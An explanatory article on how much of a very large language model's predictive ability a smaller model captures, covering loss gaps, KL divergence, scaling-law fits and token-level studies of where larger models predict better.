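# How much of a very large language model's predictive knowledge a much smaller model can capture

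## What it means for a small model to capture a large model's predictions

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary) that could come next. To generate text, it draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and predicts again. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the large language models behind today's chatbots as much bigger versions of this old idea. Bigger models generally predict text better, but they cost more to run. This raises the question of how much of a very large model's predictive ability would fit into a model tens, hundreds or thousands of times smaller, and whether the missing part is spread thinly over all text or concentrated mostly in a few rare places.

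Size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network that turn a passage into probabilities. During training, an algorithm processes an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. A mixture-of-experts model has both a total and an "active" parameter count, because it contains many parallel blocks of parameters and sends each token through only a few of them. Mistral's Large 4, for example, has one trillion parameters but only 49 billion active ones, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. A model with one billion parameters is a thousand times smaller by the total count and 49 times smaller by the active count.

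Some small models learn from ordinary text, as large ones do. Others are derived from a large model, and *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) lists three common techniques for making them. Distillation trains a small model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Pruning deletes the parameters that matter least to a trained model's performance. Quantization keeps all the parameters but stores each with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16.

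### Loss and KL divergence

The usual measure of how well a model predicts text is its cross-entropy loss, or loss for short. This is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. Loss is measured in nats per token, and lower is better. Most scaling laws, which relate a model's size to its skill, are formulas for this loss.

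If the vocabulary had only three words, a large model might continue "She set the kettle down on the" with *stove* at probability 0.7, *table* at 0.2 and *floor* at 0.1, while a small model might give them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the next word is *stove*, the large model's loss is −ln 0.7 = 0.36 nats and the small model's is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. If the next word is *floor*, the small model does better, with 1.61 nats against 2.30. Comparing the models therefore requires averaging their losses over many tokens, because the worse model can still do better on a single token.

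KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares the two predictions directly, with no need to see what came next. For each word, take the logarithm of the large model's probability divided by the small model's, weight it by the large model's probability, and add up:

KL(large‖small) = 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.085 nats

This is the average extra loss from using the small model's probabilities when words occur with the probabilities the large model assigns. It is zero only if the two predictions are identical. Swapping the two models' roles can change the value, which becomes 0.092 in the same example.

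The loss gap, which is the small model's loss minus the large model's loss on the same text, often differs from this divergence. Suppose the kettle sentence appears many times, and consider three possibilities for how often each word actually follows it.

| Actual frequency of *stove*, *table*, *floor* | Large model's loss | Small model's loss | Loss gap | KL, large to small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
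| 70%, 20%, 10% | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 60%, 25%, 15% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 1.12 | 1.03 | −0.09 | 0.09 |

Each model's predictions are the same in every row, so the KL divergence between them is too. The loss gap equals the KL divergence in the top row, where the words occur exactly as often as the large model predicts. Only that condition guarantees the match, though other frequencies could produce the same figure by chance. When the frequencies are halfway between the two models' predictions, the loss gap is almost zero, and someone who looked only at the losses would wrongly conclude that the models agree.

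The general reason is a standard identity, which *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) states for language models: a model's loss equals the entropy of the text plus the KL divergence from the text's true distribution to the model's. Entropy is the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor. It is the same for both models, so it cancels when their losses are subtracted. The loss gap is therefore the difference between the two models' divergences from the true distribution, and it does not measure how far the models are from each other.

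Real text does not come from any model's distribution, so the loss gap and the KL divergence are at best approximately equal in practice. Entropy calibration (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025, *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*) is a partial check on a large model. It tests whether the model's average uncertainty over text it generates equals its loss on human text. A model that matched human writing exactly would pass, but a model whose errors happen to cancel could also pass. Passing therefore doesn't establish that the loss gap equals the KL divergence.

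Many papers report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss gap of 0.1 nats means a perplexity about 10% higher. Models often split text into tokens differently, and Jurafsky and Martin warn that this makes perplexities hard to compare. The same is true of losses per token. Researchers can instead divide the total loss by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of bytes in the text.

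### Loss, fidelity and task scores

A claim that a small model "captures" most of a large one could refer to the small model's average loss, its agreement with the large model, or its test results. A small model can easily come close to the large one on one of these measures but not on another.

For average loss, a natural summary is the captured share, which is the small model's improvement over some baseline divided by the large model's improvement over the same baseline. This share depends heavily on the baseline. If the large model has a loss of 2.0 nats and the small one 2.4, the small model captures 8.6 of 9.0 nats, or 96%, measured from a predictor that spreads its probability evenly over 60,000 tokens and has a loss of 11.0. Measured from an older model with a loss of 3.0, it captures 0.6 of 1.0, or 60%. A captured share is close to meaningless unless its baseline is stated, and a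 very weak baseline gives almost any small model a high share.

Fidelity is how closely the small model's predictions match the large model's, whether or not either is correct. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distinguish fidelity from generalization, which is how well a model predicts new data. They measure fidelity by the average KL divergence from teacher to student and by top-1 agreement, the share of cases in which both models give the highest probability to the same option. In the kettle example, both models give *stove* the highest probability, so their top-1 agreement is complete despite a divergence of 0.085 nats. If the large model instead gives two options 51% and 49%, and the small model gives them 49% and 51%, their top answers differ but the divergence is only 0.0008 nats. The right measure depends on whether someone plans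 to use the probabilities or just the top answer.

Two models can have the same task score, such as the percentage of exam questions answered correctly, and still give different answers to many of the questions. If a large model misses only questions 1, 2 and 3 of a ten-question exam and a small model misses only 8, 9 and 10, both score 70%, but their answers differ on six questions. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) uses its title phrase for the assumption that models with similar scores are interchangeable. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) similarly distinguishes "capability" metrics (accuracy and perplexity) from "distance" metrics (KL divergence and the share of changed answers).

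Two models' accuracies limit how often they can agree. Stanton and colleagues give the example of two models that are right 55% and 95% of the time, which can agree on at most 60% of cases. A model that is right 75% of the time must agree with the 95% one on at least 70% of cases, even if the two are unrelated. High agreement between two good models may therefore show only that both are often right. The harder test of fidelity is whether the small model also reproduces the large one's mistakes and its uncertainty.

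### Three things called "the tail"

People who suspect that small models lose mainly "the tail" may mean different things. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, use "long tail" for information that seldom appears in training data, and note that the literature has no single agreed definition. They also write about the low-probability tail that text-generation methods cut off, which is a property of one prediction and not of the training data. In discussions of averages, "the tail" often means the few positions where most of the damage occurs. It helps to give each of these three meanings its own name.

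Rare cases are words, facts or tasks that seldom occur in the training data. A rare word can still be likely in context, and the small model can sometimes predict it as well as the large one. For example, if an article has already used an unusual surname five times, both models can copy it from the earlier text and predict the sixth mention with near certainty.

A concentrated gap is a loss gap that comes mostly from a small fraction of positions. For example, a company report might contain the words "compared with last year, profits", followed by *rose* or *fell* depending on two figures many pages back. Both are ordinary words in an ordinary kind of sentence. If the large model assigns 95% probability to the correct word, *fell*, and the small model assigns it 50%, the small model's loss at that position is 0.64 nats higher. If the two models match nearly everywhere else, sentences like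 this account for almost the entire loss gap.

Unlikely outcomes are the options given low probability in a single prediction. After "she poured herself a cup of", both models might give *water* 1%, well below *tea* and *coffee*. *Water* is a common word and the models agree on its probability, so this unlikely outcome is not a rare case and shows no gap between the models.

The categories can overlap, and whether they usually do is an empirical question. Average measures are poor at detecting errors about unlikely outcomes, because KL divergence weights each outcome by the probability the large model gives it. If a large model gives an event one chance in a thousand and a small model gives it one in ten thousand, their estimates differ by a factor of ten, but the divergence is only 0.0014 nats.

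### Two students with the same average gap

How a loss gap is distributed across positions can matter more than its average size. Suppose two students learn from the same large model, and text follows that model's predicted distribution, so that the loss gap equals the KL divergence. Student A trails the large model by 0.1 nats at every position. Student B matches it exactly at 98% of positions and trails by 5 nats at the other 2%. Since 0.02 × 5 = 0.1, both students have the same average loss gap and the same captured share from any baseline.

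Two students, A and B, can both have an average divergence of about 0.1 nats from the large model on yes-or-no forecasts where the large model gives "yes" a 90% probability. Student A might give "yes" about 72% every time. Student B might give it 90% in 98 cases out of 100 and roughly 0.3% in the other two.

Over a long text, both students are equally useful for estimating the large model's loss, since subtracting 0.1 from either student's loss gives the estimate. Over short passages, student B's gap from the large model varies widely. If its failures fall at random, a 50-token passage has a 36% chance of containing none, while one with three failures has a gap of 0.3 nats per token.

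Student B may be the better proxy for the large model's top choice, since its top token can differ from the large model's at no more than 2% of positions. Student A makes small errors everywhere, and any of them could change the top token where the leading candidates are close. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) explains why, using the scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities. A small change in those scores moves the leading token's margin in proportion to the change, but moves the KL divergence in proportion to its square. Many slight errors can therefore change many top choices while adding very little divergence, whereas one huge error adds a lot and changes only one choice.

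The ranking reverses if the 2% are the names, doses or dates that the user consulted the model to find. Student A's forecasts are consistently underconfident, so a user who has some of the large model's answers for comparison could correct them by moving the probabilities closer to 0 or 1. The user can't make a similar correction to student B's forecasts without knowing in advance where it fails.

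## How far apart small and large models are on average

Average loss falls with model size along a fairly regular curve, so researchers can estimate the loss gap even for sizes that nobody has trained. They train many models, record each one's loss and fit a formula to the results. The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

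L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants fitted to the measured losses. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which should equal the entropy of the text. The second term is the extra loss due to limited model size, which would remain even after perfect training. The third is the extra loss due to limited training data.

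Both penalties shrink as power laws. If α is 0.35, a tenfold increase in size divides the size penalty by 10^0.35, or about 2.2, whatever the starting size. Because the formula adds its terms, two models trained on the same data have the same data penalty, which cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other.

### Where the constants come from

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted an earlier curve to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. For models with ample data it was L = (8.8 × 10^13/N)^0.076, so each doubling of size lowers the loss by 5%. The curve has no floor, though they noted that the trend must eventually flatten. Extrapolated to a trillion parameters, it gives a loss 0.97 nats per token lower than at 1 billion, which is probably too large a gap. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted six models from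 Pythia, an open family trained on a single body of text, with and without the floor E. Leaving E out nearly halved the exponent and raised the squared error almost tenfold.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and included the floor in their fit. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of those results from a published figure and found that the 2022 constants fitted them badly. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the published constants worsened the fit. The 2022 constants implied that models should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter and the corrected ones imply about 20, but the correction barely changes the size penalty.

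### One billion parameters against one trillion

The third term disappears with unlimited data, which leaves E + A/N^α. With the 2024 constants, the size penalty A/N^α is 482.01/(10^9)^0.3478 = 0.357 nats per token for a 1-billion-parameter model and 0.032 for a 1-trillion-parameter model.

| | 2022 fit | 2024 re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
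| Loss, 1 billion parameters | 2.053 | 2.174 |
| Loss, 1 trillion parameters | 1.728 | 1.850 |
| Loss gap | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Small model's excess over E, divided by the large model's | 10.4 | 11.1 |

A gap of 0.325 nats means that the small model's perplexity is 38% higher and that, on a geometric average, it gives the actual next token about 72% as much probability as the large model does. The trillion-parameter loss in both columns is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the data was about 60 times smaller.

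How big this gap looks depends on the baseline. A uniform guess over the 50,257-token vocabulary that Kaplan and colleagues used has a loss of 10.8 nats, and the small model captures 96% of the large model's improvement over that. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* gives a rough loss of 5.40 nats for a stronger baseline, a predictor that uses only how often each token follows the one before it. Against that baseline, the small model captures 91% of the improvement. A predictor that used only each token's overall frequency would fall between the two.

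The same calculation with the 2024 constants gives shares for other model sizes. These shares are approximate because the baselines come from different text than the 2022 runs.

| Parameters | Gap to 1 trillion (nats) | Share from a uniform guess | Share from previous-token frequencies | Excess over E, as a multiple of the 1-trillion model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.763 | 91.5% | 78.5% | 25 |
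| 1 billion | 0.325 | 96.4% | 90.9% | 11 |
| 10 billion | 0.128 | 98.6% | 96.4% | 5.0 |
| 100 billion | 0.040 | 99.6% | 98.9% | 2.2 |

A uniform guess is such a weak baseline that the previous-token predictor, which uses no other context, already captures 60% of the trillion-parameter model's improvement over it. Measuring from E leaves out everything both models have learned and compares only what each still has to learn, which is 11 times as much for the small model as for the large one.

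Small gaps per token also add up. Over a 500-token page, a gap of 0.325 nats per token means the large model gives the actual text a probability about 10^70 times higher than the small model does. The gap in nats is the safest figure to quote because it requires neither a baseline nor an estimate of E.

### Training the small model for longer

Assuming unlimited data understates the gap between the models, because in practice small models often train on less data than large ones. If both models train on 20 tokens per parameter, the 2024 constants give a gap of 0.65 nats, half of which comes from the data penalty. Training the small model on the same 20 trillion tokens as the large one would remove that half, but it would take 20,000 tokens per parameter.

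Developers do train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but the budget excludes the computation needed to run the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models far above the ratio as deliberately overtrained, to get a small model that takes little computation to run. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) considers a developer who wants the quality of a conventionally trained 30-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens for users. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data would reach the same loss and save 28% of the total computation.

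They also tested how far longer training can lower a small model's loss, using 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters. The 150-million-parameter model was trained on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, or 1.5 trillion tokens, and its loss was still falling. Larger models were trained on at most 1,000 tokens per parameter, and their loss didn't plateau either. However, each further reduction took exponentially more tokens, and loss fell more slowly than the formula predicts when its constants are fitted only to training runs of ordinary length.

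The missing plateau is compatible with a lower limit on loss. In the formula, loss keeps falling as data increases but never drops below E + A/N^α. For a 150-million-parameter model, the 2024 constants give a loss of 3.22 at 20 tokens per parameter, 2.58 at 10,000, and a limit of 2.51. A 1-billion-parameter model reaches 2.53 with only 20 tokens per parameter. Making the model about seven times larger, at the same tokens per parameter, therefore lowers loss slightly more than training the small model on 500 times more data. These figures are only a guide, since none of the curves that Sardana and colleagues fitted matched their 150-million-parameter model's longest runs well.

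### Why the floor is uncertain

The elevenfold ratio is much less reliable than the gap, because it depends on E, which nobody can observe. If the two losses in the 2024 column are exactly right but the true value of E is 0.1 nats lower, the ratio falls from 11 to 3.5, while the gap stays at 0.325.

An error of that size is quite plausible. Sardana and colleagues fitted the same formula to different subsets of their own runs. E was 0.17 when they used only runs of up to 100 tokens per parameter, and 1.45 when they used all runs. The fitted exponent also rose, from 0.08 to 0.18, which largely offset the change in E. With either set of constants, a 1-billion-parameter model's loss is about 0.6 nats higher than a 1-trillion-parameter model's, but its excess over E is 1.7 times as large in the first case and 3.5 times as large in the second.

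Direct estimates of the entropy of language don't settle the matter, since they converge extremely slowly, according to *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026). There may not be a single value, because a longer context makes more of the text predictable. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) argues that, for this reason, a formula with a floor near zero may suit models with large context windows better. On that paper's data, the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gave a substantial floor, while a more flexible formula gave almost none.

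The choice of formula can change the gap as well. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested whether the size and data penalties really are independent. They found that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest, so they raised the sum of the two penalties to a power k:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

Setting k to 1 gives the 2022 formula. On the paper's own 134 training runs, the best value of k was 0.31, and E fell from 1.75 to 1.14. On three held-out runs well beyond the fitted range, the average error was 0.7%, compared with 5.2% for the additive formula.

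Their rounded constants give very different answers to the question of one billion against one trillion parameters. With unlimited data, the gap is 0.39 nats under the additive formula and 0.88 under the coupled one. If both models instead train on 316 billion tokens, the largest amount in the fitted runs, the coupled formula gives 0.45, close to the additive 0.39. The formulas roughly agree where there is data on training length and part ways in the limit where there is none. (Their text is 30% code and their tokenizer is different, so these gaps are comparable with each other but not with 0.325.)

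On the 2022 data, Videau and colleagues found a weaker interaction, with k at 0.77, and the new formula was about as accurate as the old one, so it isn't a clear replacement everywhere. But the new formula does make the agreement between the 2022 and 2024 constants weak evidence for 0.325, because both rest on the assumption that the penalties add.

Even with the formula fixed, constants that fit the same training runs well can give very different predictions. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for other constants that matched them at least as well as the standard fit. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest training budget in each set, these rival fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computation needed to reach the same loss. Some of this spread came from poor optimisation of the standard fits, but near-perfect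 fits to synthetic data also diverged widely.

### Released models in bits per byte

Measuring released models avoids the extrapolation. The usual unit is bits per byte, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Dividing the loss in nats per token by ln 2 and then by the average number of bytes per token gives bits per byte. At 4.7 bytes per token, 0.325 nats per token is 0.10 bits per byte.

A model's loss also measures how well it can compress text. Arithmetic coding can use the model's predictions to compress a text into a file whose length in bits almost exactly equals the model's total loss on that text in bits. Better predictions therefore produce a smaller file, though the recipient needs the same model to decompress it.

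*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) evaluated released models on web text from August 2026, which is too recent for most of them to have trained on. Its results imply the following losses for Pythia (2023) and Qwen2.5 (2024).

| Model | Bits per byte | Size of 1 GB of such text after compression |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million | 1.28 | 160 MB |
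| Pythia, 410 million | 0.84 | 105 MB |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 0.80 | 100 MB |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.70 | 88 MB |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.81 | 101 MB |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.71 | 88 MB |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.64 | 80 MB |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.60 | 75 MB |

The largest Qwen2.5 model shown is 64 times the size of the smallest, and the gap between them is 0.20 bits per byte. The small model achieves 97% of the large one's improvement over a uniform guess, which scores 8 bits per byte. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate the floor for this text at 0.46 bits per byte, with a plausible range of 0.38 to 0.48. The small model's excess over that floor is about 2.4 times the large model's, or 1.9 to 2.7 times across the plausible range.

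Two comparisons in the table are evidence against treating the 2024 constants as a universal rule. The two larger Pythia models differ by about 0.10 bits per byte, although one is only 12 times larger than the other. The constants give that gap for a thousandfold difference in size. Part of the reason may be that the text is unfamiliar to the Pythia models, which were trained on much older data. In the second comparison, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model roughly matches a Pythia model eight times its size. Better training can make up for a large difference in parameters, so the loss gap between two released models never depends on size alone.

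The curves that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted to released model families have exponents between 0.19 and 0.31. With those exponents, a thousandfold increase in size would reduce the excess over E by a factor of about four to nine, compared with ten under the 2022 constants. The exponents depend on the assumed floor, and in some families the larger models were also trained on more data.

### What an average leaves out

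Average loss is a good guide to average ability. Sardana and colleagues tested their models on a broad set of tasks and found that the overall score tracked loss closely. A given reduction in loss raised the score more when loss was already low. Results for single categories of test were noisier, partly because the smaller models did little better than chance on many tasks.

The overall loss gap between two models is much less informative about their scores on a particular test. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) fitted the 2022 formula separately to each benchmark, because loss falls at different rates on different benchmarks. *Signal and Noise* (2025) adds a second step, which uses an S-shaped curve to convert a model's loss on the correct answers into a test score. A sizeable loss gap hardly changes the score near either end of the curve, but in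 the steep middle it can separate a model that is mostly guessing from one that is mostly right.

The average loss gap between a small model and a large one also combines what small models in general lack with the chance effects of one training run. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training data. Such models have similar losses but make different predictions, and pooling their predictions gives a lower loss than the average of their individual losses. This disagreement shrinks by a factor of only about two to four when model size increases a thousandfold. Part of a small model's loss gap is therefore error that another small model, trained the same way with a different seed, would not share.

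The fitted curves can't show whether the gap of 0.325 nats is spread evenly over all tokens or concentrated at a few. Finding out requires comparing the two models token by token.

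## Which words the larger model predicts better

Researchers can check directly whether a loss gap is concentrated on certain tokens by running both models on the same text and subtracting their losses token by token. Because the worse model can still do better on any single token, they either follow each token across many models of increasing size or average over groups, such as common and rare words. Following single tokens suggests that the gap comes from a sizeable minority of positions. Two studies that averaged over groups, both using the Pythia models, reached opposite conclusions about rare words.

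### One token's loss across many model sizes

In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) carried out more than 110 training runs and recorded the loss at individual token positions in a fixed test text, so two appearances of the same word counted separately. To study the effect of model size, they trained 60 models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters, each on 10 billion tokens of mixed Chinese and English text, mathematics and code.

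Average loss fell smoothly as size increased, but a typical token's loss didn't. It stayed high up to a certain size, dropped over a limited range and then levelled off. Wang and colleagues described each token's loss with an S-shaped curve:

ℓ(a) = ℓ_post + Δ × [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))]

Here a is model size, which they measure by the number of operations a model performs per token, from 0.42 billion to 5 billion. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) rises from 0 to 1. Δ is how far the loss drops, ℓ_post is the loss after the drop, τ is the model size at which the drop is half complete, and λ sets how sudden the drop is.

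Suppose a token's loss drops from 3 nats to 1, with τ = 2 and λ = 4. A model of size 1 has a loss of 2.96 on this token and a model of size 3 has a loss of 1.04, so the gap between them is almost the entire drop. If τ were 6, both models would have a loss of about 3 and the gap would be nearly zero. The gap between two models therefore comes mainly from tokens whose loss drops at sizes between theirs.

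That inference holds only if the drops are narrow compared with the distance between the two models. If λ were 0.5 in the same example, the gap on this token would be only 0.49 nats, and tokens with τ well outside the range would also contribute.

The values of τ were heavily skewed. The loss on many tokens dropped at small model sizes, and on progressively fewer at larger ones, with a long tail that roughly followed a power law. When Wang and colleagues replaced every token's curve with a single average shape and kept only the values of τ, they still reproduced how fast the average loss fell at each size. The smooth scaling curve thus depends mostly on how many tokens drop at each size. They found the same pattern during a single model's training. The loss on a given token dropped at about the same point in runs with different random seeds, so the timing seems to depend mostly on the token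 and its context, and much less on chance.

The reconstruction tests the average curve, and it could also succeed if the drops were fairly broad but similar in shape, so it is weaker evidence about how concentrated the gap is. The scaling formula with the 2024 constants puts the gap between 400 million and 6 billion parameters at about 0.30 nats. The median drop that Wang and colleagues measured was about 0.8 nats. If all drops were that large, more than a third of tokens would have to drop between those two sizes to produce the gap. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different texts, some tokens get worse with size, and a few very large drops could reduce the number needed. Still, a third is far more than the 2% of positions that produced student B's whole gap in the earlier example.

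The training budget also limits what this experiment could find. With 10 billion tokens, the 6-billion-parameter models were trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, while the 400-million-parameter models were trained on about 25. If a fact appears only a few times in 10 billion tokens, models of every size tested may fail to learn it, in which case it adds nothing to the measured gap. With a thousand times more text, a large model might learn it even if a small one still could not. The experiment also tested no model larger than 6 billion parameters, so applying its results to a trillion-parameter model is an extrapolation.

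### Small models as earlier stages of large ones

An older study, *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022), covered a much wider range of model sizes. It used OPT, a family of open models from Meta with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The researchers measured the losses of copies of each model, saved at many points in training, on 102,350 tokens from books. They sorted tokens by whether the loss had settled, was still falling or was rising after the first 10% of training. About 60% of tokens fitted one of these descriptions.

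When the 1.3-billion-parameter model had stopped improving on a token, the larger models had too. But smaller models were often still improving on tokens where the 175-billion-parameter model had stopped. Most of the tokens on which models had stopped improving were prepositions, determiners, punctuation marks and the later pieces of split words. Large models first behaved as the small models did on the same tokens, then learned things the small models never did.

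Xia and colleagues plotted the loss on each group of tokens against the model's overall perplexity, and the curves for models of different sizes nearly coincided. A fully trained small model therefore resembles a large model from earlier in its training. But each curve averages over a group of tokens, so the curves don't show how often two models choose the same next word.

Xia and colleagues also looked for text to which small models assign a higher probability than large ones do. They couldn't write any by hand. Larger models had a lower loss even on wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and on strings of random tokens, so a low loss on a statement isn't evidence that a model treats it as true. The researchers succeeded only when they subtracted the 30-billion-parameter model's probabilities from the 125-million-parameter model's and generated text from the difference. The text was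 grammatical but strange in content, for example "Fortunately, it wasn't all that great". This fits the finding about settled tokens, since the small model has most of the grammar but lacks much of the knowledge of what people are likely to say.

### Conflicting findings about rare words

Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) found in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* that rare words account for much of the remaining gap, as might be expected if grammar comes first. They wanted to know why larger models' predictions match human reading speed less well than smaller models' do. They tested four model families, GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Pythia, with 70 million to 66 billion parameters. They used stories, newspaper editorials, an Agatha Christie novel and short passages for which the time people spent reading each word had been measured.

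They divided these measurements into five equal groups by how common the word was in a sample of 33 billion words. The difference between small and large models was biggest in the rarest fifth. The Pythia models' training history suggests that this difference arose after roughly the first 2 billion training tokens. Until then, models of all sizes were learning common words and made similar predictions. By the end of training, the larger models predicted better, and their advantage was greater for rarer words.

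Chung and Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, reached the opposite conclusion, that larger models have a lower overall loss mainly because they predict common words better. They mainly studied the size of the tokenizer's vocabulary, but they also compared models of different sizes. They measured loss on the 2,500 most frequent words in a large collection of educational web pages, which make up about three quarters of the words in such text. The test text came from Paloma, a benchmark covering hundreds of kinds of English text and code. The average loss on the common words was 4.48 nats for the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, 3.76 for the 1-billion one and 3.38 for the 6.9-billion one. It fell similarly in OLMo-2, a newer open family, from 3.39 nats at 1 billion parameters to 3.07 at 7 billion.

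### Averages, totals and the meaning of "rare"

Both conclusions can be true. The larger model can have a bigger advantage on each uncommon word and still get most of its total advantage from common words, because common words occur more often. Suppose 750 words of a 1,000-word text are common, and the larger model's advantage is 0.2 nats on each common word and 0.5 nats on each of the others. The common words then contribute 150 nats to the total advantage, and the other 250 words contribute 125.

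This ambiguity doesn't arise in the study by Oh and colleagues because all five groups are the same size, so the group with the largest average gap also contributes the most. But two features of the data may exaggerate the result. For three of the four texts, the researchers tracked readers' eyes and discarded the words they skipped. People tend to skip short, common words, so the sample probably contains fewer of these than ordinary text. Rare words are also more likely to be split into several tokens, and a word's loss is the sum of its tokens' losses. A rare word can therefore show a larger gap than a common one even if the gap per token is the same.

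Another choice is whether to average over occurrences or over distinct words. An average over distinct words gives *the* no more weight than a word that appears once. The two averages can differ considerably. *Paloma* (2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark, found that about 5% of the distinct items in the vocabulary accounted for roughly half of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model's total loss on web text. These items mostly had a low average loss and contributed so much only because they appear so often.

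The same paper compared that model with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia on each vocabulary item. The larger model had a lower loss on every kind of text, but the share of distinct items that the smaller one predicted better ranged from 8.5% in a set of web pages to 32.1% in a set of tweets. The smaller model did better more often on rare items. Chance probably explains many of its better results, since either model can easily do better on an item that occurs only a few times in the test. In one collection, the smaller model also predicted the word *I* slightly better on average, and chance is a less likely explanation there because the word occurred 14,703 times.

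"Rare" also has several meanings in this research. In *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026), a study of training algorithms, rare tokens are the least frequent ones that together make up a third of all text. Chung and Kim define rare words far more narrowly in an appendix, as the last 10,000 on a list of 333,333 words from the web. Each of these words appears about once in every 100 million words, so together they make up roughly one word in 10,000.

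| Study | Words outside the common group, or labelled rare | Approximate share of text |
|---|---|---|
| *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* | Least frequent tokens | 33% |
| Chung and Kim, main comparison | All words except the 2,500 most common | 25% |
| Oh and colleagues | Rarest fifth of the words they analysed | 20% |
| Chung and Kim, appendix | Last 10,000 words on a list of 333,333 | 0.01% |

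### What the published figures imply

Chung and Kim's average loss on common words is 3.38 nats for the largest Pythia model, well above the model's overall loss of 2.26, although common words are usually easier to predict. The average may count each of the 2,500 words equally, or the overall loss may include many easy word fragments. In either case, the fall in the common-word average from 4.48 to 3.38 doesn't measure how much common words contribute to the overall gap.

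In the paper's other figures, common words accounted for about 48% of the total loss of the 160-million-parameter model and almost 70% for the two larger ones, while the overall loss fell from 4.32 to 2.51 and then to 2.26. Multiplying each share by the overall loss shows that common words contributed 0.48 × 4.32 = 2.07 nats for the smallest model and 0.70 × 2.26 = 1.58 for the largest. The rest of the loss fell from 2.25 nats to 0.68. Taken at face value, these figures imply that about three quarters of the improvement came from words outside the common group, which contradicts the paper's conclusion.

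Splitting the range of sizes gives a different picture.

| Models compared | Fall in overall loss | From the 2,500 common words | From everything else | Common words' part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million to 1 billion | 1.81 | 0.32 | 1.49 | 17% |
| Pythia, 1 billion to 6.9 billion | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 70% |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion to 7 billion | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 57% |

The top row is hard to trust. With the 2024 constants, the scaling formula predicts a gap of 0.32 nats between 160 million and 1 billion parameters, less than a fifth of the reported 1.81. Its prediction for the next row, 0.17, is much closer to the reported 0.25. The 160-million-parameter model's loss also looks high compared with Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' web-text results. Even a 14-million-parameter Pythia model had only 1.6 times the loss of the 1-billion-parameter one there, whereas Chung and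 Kim's 160-million-parameter model has 1.7 times the loss. Something specific to that model or its evaluation may have inflated the figure, and the jump in the common words' share from 48% to 70% depends entirely on that figure.

In the two remaining rows, common words contribute more than half of the gap, as Chung and Kim claim, but they also make up about three quarters of ordinary text. If the same is true of the Paloma text, the gap per occurrence is about 2.3 times as large for other words as for common ones in OLMo-2, and 1.3 times as large in Pythia. An error of one percentage point in either of the rounded Pythia shares could bring that ratio below 1. The OLMo-2 shares, which Chung and Kim give as 71% and 72.5%, are precise enough to keep the ratio above 1. In their own OLMo-2 figures, therefore, common words contribute more in total but less common words gain more each time they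 occur, which is consistent with Oh and colleagues.

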